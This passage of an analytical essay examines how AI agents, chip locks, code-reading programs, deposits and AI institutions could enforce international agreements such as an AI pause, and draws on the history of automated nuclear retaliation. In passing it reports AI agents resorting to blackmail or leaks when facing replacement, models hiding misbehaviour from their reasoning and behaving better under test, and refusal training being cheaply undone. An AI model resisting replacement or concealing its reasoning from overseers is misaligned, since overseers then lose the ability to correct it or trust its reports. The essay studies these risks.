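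Elster also noticed a difference that matters even more for machines, which is that Ulysses had ropes and a crew to restrain him, while a society has almost nothing outside itself to hold it to its word. People can still act against a constitution, however strict it is. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) therefore asked what could serve as the ropes when a political community tries to bind itself. Machine enforcement might, but it would also take away the last resort of acting against the agreement, which the older debate could take for granted.

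People who cannot change an agreement lawfully may attack whatever enforces it. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought that trying to make a form of government eternal was more dangerous than making orderly change easy. He compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up because the restraint might enrage them.

Elster wrote that many countries compromise by letting an independent central bank decide monetary policy, because a fixed rule for the money supply would be too rigid and a rule that covered every contingency would be impossibly complicated. He suggested that a large majority in the legislature could be allowed to dismiss the bank's board if it proved disastrously inflexible. An AI treaty could give a similar body discretion over the limit, though each rival would then have to trust that body's members.

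### A power that also serves threats

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because people can use it to cooperate or to do harm. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, becomes more effective if the criminals can guarantee they will restore the files. States that can bind AI-controlled weapons to complicated conditions may threaten each other more often, and take larger risks to see who gives way first.

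One party to a pause could use it to extort the other. Suppose A and B each get 3 from a pause that either may leave. If A left, B would follow at once and each would get 1. A demands a payment of 1.5 to stay. B can refuse, because A would lose 2 by leaving. But A could first hand the decision to a machine that A cannot stop and that will leave the pause unless B pays. B would then get 1 by refusing and 1.5 by paying, so B would pay and A would end up with 4.5.

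In this case, an irrevocable pause would protect B, because A could not threaten to leave. But it would harm a state that signed an unfair pause under some other threat, such as an embargo, because that state could never reopen the terms after the threat had gone. The risk of extortion is therefore a reason against both letting one party leave freely and making the stronger party's terms permanent.

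Hammond and colleagues also warned that binding commitments can leave people without recourse when a machine makes a mistake. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. They at least had the power to intervene, but someone who wants to make a threat believable has a reason to remove that power.

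The case against restricting this technology is that commitments also protect people. A state that can bind itself never to pay extortionists gives them less reason to try, and Hammond and colleagues noted that the power to commit, used carefully, generally benefits whoever has it. In the example above, however, that benefit goes to A. Hammond and colleagues suggested restricting the areas in which AI systems may make binding commitments, and designing systems that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. They also proposed relying more on reputation. Extortionists can build a reputation too, but only by carrying out some threats that also hurt themselves and escaping punishment for them.

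## How AI systems could hold parties to an agreement

How much people could still correct during a machine-enforced pause depends on the kind of machine enforcing it. Researchers have proposed AI agents that refuse to break a treaty, locks built into chips, programs that read each other's code before acting, deposits that a party would forfeit by cheating, and a joint AI institution that holds the weapons. Each would remove a different decision from human control and leave a different group of people able to undo it. Most of them also share the separate problem of establishing that a breach has occurred.

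### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make it harder for governments to make believable promises. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, pointed out that a human official may refuse an order to break a treaty, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. An agent that follows its government's orders regardless of the law lacks these restraints, and the government can deny having ordered the agent's actions. In experiments they cited, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Even an honest government would struggle to convince its rival that its agents were keeping the treaty.

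The proposed remedy is an agent that obeys its government except where an order would breach a named treaty. It reads the order, the treaty and any other texts the treaty requires it to consult, such as the rulings of an arbitration panel. Before acting, it reasons in writing about which provisions the order might breach, weighing the possible readings of each to estimate how likely a breach is. If that likelihood exceeds the level the parties have accepted, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. Suppose an official tells an agent to split a forbidden training run into ten smaller runs and merge the results. An agent that considered the treaty's purpose could refuse, whereas a lock that measured only the size of each run would allow them all.

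Governments would give up the ability to break the treaty through their own agents. They would lose little while human staff could do the same work, but a great deal once they could not. Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the method might even produce "nearly irrevocable commitments" to share the future benefits of AI with other states. But they left open when and how a state could withdraw, and how irrevocable a commitment is depends on those terms. If the treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, an agent that follows the treaty will refuse to act against it only until the six months are up, but if the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the agent may go on refusing after a parliament has voted to leave.

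A government could also evade a treaty by replacing its AI agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi argued that a government should be legally responsible for what its agents do because they assumed it could halt them at a moment's notice. A government with that power could halt the agents and give their work to others that weren't built to follow the treaty, unless the treaty also covered those agents and someone could check compliance.

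A state could also revise the terms less openly, by changing how the agents interpret them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of how the parties have applied a treaty since they signed it. Agents would learn this partly from digital records, and a state could add large numbers of false ones. The Pravda network, a collection of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda, has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggested that agents could rely only on authenticated records. They also suggested that the agents' own decisions, perhaps hundreds of thousands a year for each agent, might count as evidence of what the treaty means. That would make it harder for one state to distort the meaning,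 but anyone who thought the agents had misread the treaty would have to argue against a very large body of precedent.

The agents also need legal skill. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition in 2025, the judges gave them average to superior marks but found the substantive analysis weak. Models have improved a great deal since then. I don't expect legal skill to remain the main obstacle, because a more skilled agent can also write a more convincing excuse for breaking the rules.

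The parties also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to expose such excuses. Models have correctly described the method for finding a rule of customary law and then not used it. When developers penalised models for openly reasoning about misbehaviour, the models learned to leave those thoughts out. Maas and Olasunkanmi replied that people cannot read a human judge's mind either, and that the parties could test the agents until the parties agreed with the rulings. But an agent may recognise a test and behave better during it.

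### Locks on AI chips

Enforcing an agreement takes less judgement when hardware can block violations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor". All data and instructions travelling to or from the chip pass through this processor, so it can block a computation that breaks the rules.

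In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worked out how states could share control of such chips. In their basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and a chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them with its own cryptographic key. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid set stops working. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

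A government could then neither run a forbidden computation on chips in its own territory nor change the rule by itself. Jefferson wanted laws to expire so that each generation would be free, but when these rules expire, owners lose the use of their chips. Aarne and Petrie suggested that chips with expired rules could fall back on basic rules that always allowed small computations, though they thought this would be technically very hard. They also considered letting owners decline any update, so that rules could in practice only become looser. But then nobody could lower the limit on training runs if smaller ones turned out to be dangerous.

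A blunter version lets each bloc shut down much of the other's AI. Every chip needs an operating licence that both blocs must keep renewing, and either can refuse. Aarne and Petrie did not expect blocs to use this power regularly, but thought having it would help a state that was falling behind negotiate a slower pace or a share of the technology. It would be just as useful for making unreasonable demands, since the chips might by then be running hospitals and banks.

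States that can make their own chips could leave the agreement gradually by producing some without locks, which would give the others time to respond. A state that secretly found a way through the locks could leave much faster. Aarne and Petrie compared this danger with an agreement in which the processors only report what the chips are doing. Suppose each side values keeping the agreement at 1, winning the race at *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *D*, and otherwise the side that defects first wins with probability *P*, then defecting is worth *W*(1 − *D*)*P*. The agreement holds if this is less than 1. With *D* at 0.1, *P* must be below about 0.74 if *W* is 1.5, and below about 0.56 if *W* is 2.

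Locks could raise *P*. A state that has broken its own locks can race while its rival's chips remain locked, and it can refuse to sign the new rules that would release them. If the chips only reported, the rival could start racing as soon as it noticed the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore thought an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough to gain a decisive lead. This is a serious objection to automatic enforcement, because the locks would still restrict the state that had complied after its rival broke the agreement.

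### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed how two sides could cooperate without a penalty or an outside enforcer. Each side submits a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other's text before choosing. The simplest useful program for the pause would be "If the other program's text is the same as mine, pause. Otherwise, race."

If A and B both submit this program, the texts match, so both pause and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, even a program that differs by a comma, B's program races, and A gets 1 by racing or 0 by pausing. Neither side can gain by switching, and no one facing this program can race against a paused rival. However, two programs that always race are also in equilibrium, so the sides still have to agree on which program to submit.

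Because the texts must match, neither side can revise its program alone. If A corrects an error in its copy and B does not, the pause ends. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more tolerant program, which usually runs the other program to see what it would do and then does the same. Two programs that always did this would run each other forever, so each occasionally cooperates without running the other. If each does so a tenth of the time, two such programs check each other about ten levels deep on average and then both pause. A side that always raced against such a program would get 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 on average, well below the 3 it would get if both paused. A could therefore rewrite its program without ending the pause, as long as the new version still paused.

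Tennenholtz also proved that suitable programs can support any outcome that gives each side more than it could secure alone. Such outcomes can be very unfair. In the example, each side can secure 1. A might announce a program that races six times in ten if B always pauses, and every time otherwise. B would get 1.2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, while A would get 3.6 if B accepted.

All this assumes that the program the parties are shown is the one that will act, and that nobody can replace it later. Modern AI systems do not easily meet either condition. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a short program. Two governments could compare the weights in their copies of a model without understanding them, but each would still have to show that this model, and no other, controlled its data centres, because a party that can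 swap the model can leave the agreement.

### Deposits and closed options

The proposals so far bind both sides at once. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do alone to assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. One answer is a *foreclosure guarantee*, a step that makes the feared act impossible or extremely difficult later. For example, developers might remove a model's ability to design new weapons, or train it to refuse to design them, even for the US government.

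Models increasingly help build their successors, so a model that refused to design weapons might still help build a successor that would design them. Patell and Guest considered requiring each model to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. They warned that this would be extremely hard to achieve, and dangerous if it worked, because people may need to change a model's goals to prevent accidents. The same technique could also preserve badly chosen or malicious principles indefinitely.

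In an *escrow* arrangement, a party deposits something valuable with a third party, which keeps or destroys it if the depositor breaks its word. The depositor can still break its word, but it would lose the deposit. Patell and Guest suggested that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise, and the host could seize them if it did not. This avoids a problem with deposits that have a return date, which is that a state could wait to get its money back and break the promise the next day.

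They were less sure how large the deposit should be. In the pause example, a deposit worth 2 is enough, just as a fine of 2 was. But if winning made a state so rich that it valued the same deposit at only 0.2, racing alone would bring 3.8, more than the 3 from pausing. A state with a decisive lead might also take the deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of a breach, so the state would have to strike its rival and the host together.

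Patell and Guest's most automatic proposal is a switch that cuts the power to important American military data centres if it detects that the United States has launched a first strike. They were unsure whether anybody should be able to override it. A false alarm could be disastrous if nobody can, but a government that has decided to attack will probably get whoever controls the override to use it. They thought it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today, and far from obvious that it should. Even if it accepted the switch, it could later build data centres that the switch did not reach.

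### A joint AI institution with weapons

An enforcer without weapons may fail once one party is strong enough to ignore it. In the earlier example of the two pies, an enforcer could prevent the war by holding B to a promise to give up half of the second year's pie. But when the time came to hand it over, B would be the stronger side and would rather keep the whole pie, so the enforcer would have to be strong enough to make B share it.

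*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post from 2026, proposes that AI systems could hold states to an agreement. It argues that if no state outgrows the rest, all of them would gain by having AI systems negotiate a settlement in which they give up hard power, the ability to compel others by force, in exchange for whatever they can get. AI systems given control of the weapons would then enforce the terms. Leaders might come to accept this because they would already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and because the deal would only have to be better than a war or a hopeless military disadvantage.

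The post argues that small early deals should grow into comprehensive and permanent ones, possibly very fast, because parties who have found acceptable terms would rather give up hard power forever than leave the balance of power open to challenge. That is plausible for parties who are sure what they want, but those who expect to learn more have a reason to keep some terms open, as the option value of a revisable pause showed. A state that expects to grow stronger would also want something in return for giving up its prospects. The post allows that parties who value a flexible future might leave some areas open. It also acknowledges that the settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made, and that the leaders of the major powers could use it to permanently dispossess everyone else.

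One commenter objected that the post ignored an obvious alternative, in which rising stakes make the risk of losing intolerable and the rivals fight before they can agree. The commenter asked why AI should improve coordination faster than it increases the danger that one side takes everything. The post notes that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate, but this doesn't establish which effect would be stronger. Another commenter expected deliberate agreements to replace much of the evolutionary competition that pessimistic forecasts assume, and took this as one reason humanity did not need to be able to correct itself. That seems too hopeful if a few leaders write the terms, because a lasting agreement would then protect their mistakes as well.

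Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) concluded in *AGI and Lock-in* that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argued that this is feasible, but did not argue that anybody would choose it. Their conclusion assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, a way to give AI systems the intended goals, and an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power.

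In their argument, the institution would store its founding goals as digital information, with error correction and copies in many places, and AI systems would apply them. Because a system's goals might change as it learned, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original for important decisions, explain the situation and ask for its judgement. It could also take a majority vote among several copies. If each of five copies has an independent one-in-ten chance of having drifted, the chance that most have drifted is less than 1%. Voting does not help if all the copies share a flaw from the start. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from pursuing it, and in an extreme case could halt progress in philosophy or technology. It could deal with outside threats by watching everybody closely enough to stop them building rival weapons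 or institutions.

No constitution has approached this scale of lock-in. But Finnveden and colleagues also described an institution that resists every source of change except the decisions of certain people, so great stability is compatible with a right to revise. The founders would have to include that right, and the enforcer would have to keep respecting it even though nobody could force it to once it held the weapons.

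### Whether anyone can trust the enforcer

Rivals could check a lock more easily than an AI institution. Aarne and Petrie suggested that two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would shut down if its two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. No comparable procedure exists for finding out what an advanced AI system will do when the stakes are highest.

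In March 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy. In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report covers misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

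A rival government would need at least as much access as METR had, but the owner might regard the system as a military secret. According to Patell and Guest, the rival government would have to be convinced that the systems it knew about would behave as promised and that there were no others.

An AI enforcer might also resist the people entitled to revise its terms. Maas and Olasunkanmi cited tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or their company changed direction, often against direct orders. Those agents weren't built to enforce a treaty, and a joint project with years to prepare might do better. But in 2026 Patell and Guest still described making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved problem, which makes it hard to justify giving such a system weapons that nobody could take back.

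The parties might reasonably accept some risk, since racing is dangerous too. Suppose the pause is worth 3 to each side, racing is worth 1, and a failure of the enforcer would leave each side with −10. The enforcer is then worth having if it fails less than about 15% of the time. If it holds the weapons and a failure would leave each side with −100, the limit falls to about 2%. But the parties would have to know whether a system's failure rate was below the limit, and Patell and Guest pointed out that the technology for verifying how an AI system will behave is still at an early stage.

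### Who can retrain it

An AI system that enforces an agreement today may not enforce it after retraining. Patell and Guest noted that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. If A runs its own treaty-following agents, A's engineers can therefore retrain them to stop following the treaty. The pause in the earlier example held only if A lost more than 1 by switching off the device, and cheap retraining brings that loss close to zero.

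The parties could try to place the AI enforcer's weights in joint custody, so that neither could alter them alone. They could also set their chips to run only models that both had approved. Whoever signs the rules for the chips would then have control, but only until somebody makes enough chips without this restriction. Removing everybody's access would stop anyone from taking control in these ways, but it would also stop people from repairing an enforcer that had the wrong goals or had misread the treaty.

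Whoever controls retraining and computing power decides whether the agreement can be revised, whatever the treaty says about amendments. If two parliaments vote to raise the limit on training runs, but only one government's engineers can retrain the agents and authorize use of the chips, that government decides whether the vote has any effect.

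## Automated nuclear retaliation as a binding commitment

No government has yet had a machine enforce a treaty, but nuclear strategists began thinking more than sixty years ago about machines that would carry out a threat. Nuclear retaliation has the same weakness as B's embargo in the earlier example, because it does the victim no good once the bombs have fallen. The American strategist Herman Kahn wrote that if a president's anger had long enough to cool, revenge might look less sensible than saving what was left, according to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a compendium of his work. An enemy who expects a president to reason like that may risk an attack, and a machine that retaliated by itself would remove that expectation.

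### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined a fully automatic retaliation device. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would build a device able to kill everybody on Earth, bury it thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, this seemed the ideal way to deter a direct attack, since any Soviet leader who ordered one would die with his whole population.

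Kahn then rejected the Doomsday Machine. Wohlstetter lists six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is about as inexorable as possible, so nobody can control it. Kahn objected that if deterrence ever failed, the machine would kill too many people too automatically, and no human could step in. Giving leaders a switch would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any Western country would spend billions to give a few individuals that much power over the world. He reported that, when forced to choose, most people preferred a force that was secure against accidents but that a clever attack could defeat to one that no attack could destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war.

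Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, with its own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. This is Schelling's problem of incompatible commitments with much higher stakes.

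A threat of retaliation can deter an attack even if retaliation is not certain. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if its victim did not retaliate and lose 100 if it did. The attacker would expect to gain only if the chance of retaliation were below one in eleven, so officers who would refuse to launch four times out of five would still deter the attack. Now suppose the victim's sensors raise a false alarm every ten years. A fully automatic system would start a war each time, whereas officers who wrongly launched in one false alarm out of a hundred would start one every thousand years on average. In a related point, Kahn wrote that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage.

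This argument holds only if the officers are alive and can reach their missiles. An attacker who expects to kill the leadership and cut its communications in the first few minutes may believe there is almost no chance of retaliation. Soviet planners worried about such a "decapitating" strike.

### How Perimeter worked

In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet commission recommended that the country plan to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The plan depended on getting a launch order to the surviving missiles through a wrecked command system. One solution was Perimeter, which used rockets to carry the order. Podvig's account relies heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet rocket forces. Together with other accounts, it suggests the following sequence:

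1. The leadership switches the system on. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. After a warning, the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably confer by telephone, and could then issue a "preliminary command". This was not an order to launch. It opened the channels for one, and it authorised a reserve command post to give the order if certain conditions were met.
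2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The instruments would have measured things such as light, radiation and pressure.
3. The system checks whether the leadership is still there. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people familiar with Perimeter, explained to KPBS (2009) that if it could still reach the high command, it would shut itself off and leave the decision to them.
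4. If there have been explosions and nobody at the top answers, the reserve post sends the launch order to the command rockets.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order directly to the missiles. Local crews need not do anything.

The Soviets rehearsed the last two steps on 13 November 1984. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described how a radio station near Moscow sent an order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a larger missile in Kazakhstan, which launched itself towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart, but at first saw nothing unusual in the test.

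### Whether anybody still had to decide

The command rockets, the test and the need for someone senior to switch the system on are fairly well established. Experts disagree about the fourth step. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present to perform some mechanical procedures, and that the rest was "totally automated". RAND also treated the system, popularly called Dead Hand, as automated, and listed a false indication from it among three ways a nuclear war might start inadvertently.

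*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) contains conflicting testimony from Soviet insiders. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in December 1992 that Dead Hand was in place and that nobody needed to push a button. Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. He said that two senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had then rejected it and it was never built. According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted.

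A Soviet document from 1985 supports Surikov. In it Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Pavel Podvig discussed the document in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) and concluded that Perimeter was quite different from the system Belyakov wanted. This seems right, at least for 1985. Belyakov was writing for colleagues, so he had no foreign audience to mislead, and he is unlikely to have asked for a system that the armed forces had already tested the previous November.

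Part of the confusion may come from the names. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with the former Central Committee adviser Vitalii Kataev, describes Dead Hand as one of two ways to trigger the command rockets. If so, the Soviets could have deployed the rockets without the automatic trigger. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets had planned full automation but dropped the plan and kept a "human firewall".

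The firewall's value depended on the crew's instructions, and Podvig wrote that nobody outside knows how much freedom they had. He nevertheless concluded that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode and that somebody in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation. If the crew had orders to launch whenever the conditions were met, they only operated the machine. If they could wait, or ask whether the war still had a purpose, the Soviet Union had kept some control but made retaliation less certain.

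### What a secret threat can do

Soviet officials did not tell the United States about Perimeter, and George Shultz, the Secretary of State when it entered service, did not know it existed. A threat cannot influence someone who has never heard of it, so Perimeter could not have deterred an American president from trying to kill the Soviet leadership. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* had satirized the same mistake in 1964. Belyakov evidently understood this, because he wanted the Soviet Union to notify its adversary when it activated his automatic system.

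Thompson gave three reasons for the secrecy. Soviet officials were so secretive that they did not even tell their own arms negotiators. They also feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system if they knew about it. The third reason was that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. If radar seemed to show incoming missiles, the leaders might think they had ten minutes to retaliate or lose the chance. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the radar had picked up missiles or a flock of geese, since retaliation would follow even if they died. Thompson thought the system had made the world safer on balance.

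His argument shows that a commitment can be useful even if the adversary never learns of it, provided that it changes what its owner feels obliged to do. How much Perimeter changed this depends on how strongly Soviet leaders felt they had to launch early. Podvig thought the pressure was weak, because the country planned to retaliate after the first explosions and expected enough missiles to survive. One Soviet estimate was that only about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Korobushin instead remembered the main objective as launching as soon as the enemy did, and said that an order could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. If he was right, there was real pressure for Perimeter to relieve, though his own forces' preparations suggest that they did not rely on it for this.

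### Petrov's false alarm

Much of the case for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons rests on a single false alarm on 26 September 1983. A computer at the Soviet centre for early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and a few minutes later it reported several more. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software when they checked, but they could not see any launches in the satellite images. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

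Petrov considered things that the program did not take into account. He thought that a sudden attack was unlikely even in a tense year and that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and he knew that the satellites were new and unreliable. Somebody could have written each of these into the software as a rule, but only by thinking of it beforehand, whereas an officer can consider something for the first time while the alarm is sounding.

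Podvig thought that popular accounts crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerated the danger, because there were several command centres between Petrov and the leadership, and others would probably have recognised the mistake. Even if they had not, he expected that the leaders would only issue the preliminary command and wait for explosions. Perimeter would not have launched that night on the satellites' evidence alone, since it also required nuclear detonations and silence from Moscow. The incident is therefore better evidence against acting on a single sensor than against every kind of automation.

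Requiring several signals helps less if one event can produce them all. An earthquake might both set off the seismic sensors and cut the cables to Moscow. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis. Keeping it off lowers the risk in peacetime, but the risk remains in a crisis, when commanders are most nervous and other things are most likely to go wrong.

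A less famous incident may be better evidence of how people use discretion. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised that the order was a mistake. Thirty copies of one program would presumably all have responded the same way. Podvig noted that crews doubted such signals partly because the equipment broke down so often, so people may be less inclined to question better machines. The American operators who shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had trusted their equipment.

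### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence experts, Lowther and McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system because faster weapons were leaving its leaders less time to respond to an attack. A Soviet bomber took hours to arrive, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile takes about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes to respond. They suggested that the president could decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and order it. This goes well beyond Perimeter, a backup in case leaders had been killed, because the AI would judge the attack and select the response while the president was still alive.

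Lowther and McGiffin also described three alternatives. The United States could make its missiles mobile so that enough would survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, or place fast weapons near its rivals in the hope that shared danger would bring them to negotiate. They acknowledged that AI fails in many ways and cannot learn nuclear war by repeated practice. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions rather than any one solution.

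The proposal quickly drew criticism. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it as giving AI control over the launch button. In the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet*, O'Brien (2019) doubted that the time to decide on a response had shrunk much. Over a long distance, Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, and cruise missiles off the American coast had threatened Washington for decades. Missile submarines at sea would survive in any case. The objection is strong because a force that can survive an attack makes retaliation credible without anyone having to decide in six minutes.

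O'Brien also argued that a machine would have to act on bad evidence. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war, then destroy many of those sensors and the networks connecting them once it began. A program that plays the board game Go, by contrast, always knows where the pieces are. AI has improved enormously since 2019 and now handles ambiguous information far better than O'Brien expected, but even a highly capable system cannot get data from a destroyed sensor. He wanted AI to help people decide, and suggested cheaper ways to give them time, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

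The United States has had a human alternative to Perimeter. It once kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but a person had to decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate on their own if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions. These are nearly the same conditions that Perimeter checked. Delegation leaves the decision to launch to human judgement, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and Blair wanted it revoked.

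### Human control as official policy

American policy has since moved against full automation. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. This declaration sets a standard for officials but does not prohibit any particular system.

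On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement. The readout does not define human control or mention any way to check it. Trump and Xi's pledge in Shenzhen in November 2026 covers major military operations more generally and is just as vague about how it would work.

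The missing definition matters because a person can make the decision in advance. Perimeter would have acted only after Soviet leaders had activated it, and in Lowther and McGiffin's plan the president would approve every response beforehand, so someone could call either arrangement human control. A stricter reading would require a person to decide after the attack has begun, and to be free to do nothing. Only this reading rules out handing the threat to a machine, and it also preserves the hesitation that an attacker might count on.

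Russia was not a party to either pledge. In 2020 it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautioned that Russia may have written this to keep attackers guessing, and that its actual procedures may not have changed much. But if Russia came to rely on launching before any explosion, its officers would have much less time to discover a mistake like the one in 1983.

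### Differences between a nuclear threat and a halt to a race

The Soviet Union needed nobody's consent to build Perimeter, its nuclear retaliation system, and its leaders could leave it off until a crisis. An AI pause cannot be enforced that way. A lock on one country's chips is no use to another if the first country's leaders decide when to switch it on, so the lock has to run every day and check a lot of ordinary activity. If it checked 10,000 computing jobs a day and wrongly blocked one in 100,000, it would make a mistake about every ten days. People would need a quick way to correct these mistakes, and Perimeter offers no model for one.

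Most of the mistakes would at least do little harm. A weather model blocked by mistake can run the next day, and each error gives engineers a chance to repair the system. Nobody could learn about Perimeter's worst faults this way without a nuclear war. Automating a pause is therefore much less risky than automating retaliation, unless the enforcer also holds weapons or can shut down a country's essential services.

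Breaches of an AI pause would also be harder to recognise than nuclear explosions. Kahn noticed a similar difficulty with arms treaties. Inspectors may use only the methods that the parties agreed at the start, while a cheat can draw on later research to find ways around them for as long as the treaty lasts. A cheat who is caught can exploit any ambiguity in the evidence or accuse the other side of cheating first. Perimeter's designers could choose a few physical signs and leave them unchanged for decades, but an AI agreement would need new rules as researchers found new ways to train models, and someone would need the power to write them.

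Human discretion also weakens deterrence more in a pause. In the nuclear example, officers who refused to launch nine times out of ten would still leave a one-in-ten chance of retaliation, which is just enough to deter an attack. In the pause, racing gains a side 1 and the device fines it 2, so the device has to impose the fine more than half the time to deter racing. If officials cancelled the fine nine times out of ten, the offender would lose only 0.2 on average, and both sides would race. A larger fine would leave more room for discretion but would make the enforcer's mistakes more harmful.

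The parties could not keep their enforcement system secret either. Soviet officials hid Perimeter partly so that the Americans could not learn to disable it, but B will not trust the locks on A's chips until its engineers have examined them. Those engineers may then learn how to trigger the locks on A's data centres while keeping B's running.

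## Two blockchain contracts that people tried to undo

Perimeter never launched anything in earnest, so nobody knows how people would have behaved if it had gone wrong. Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, provides better evidence. A blockchain is a record of who owns what, kept in matching copies on many independent computers. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by its own rules. Ethereum's founders advertised it as a platform for programs that would "run exactly as programmed", and promised that nobody could cheat, censor or interfere with them.

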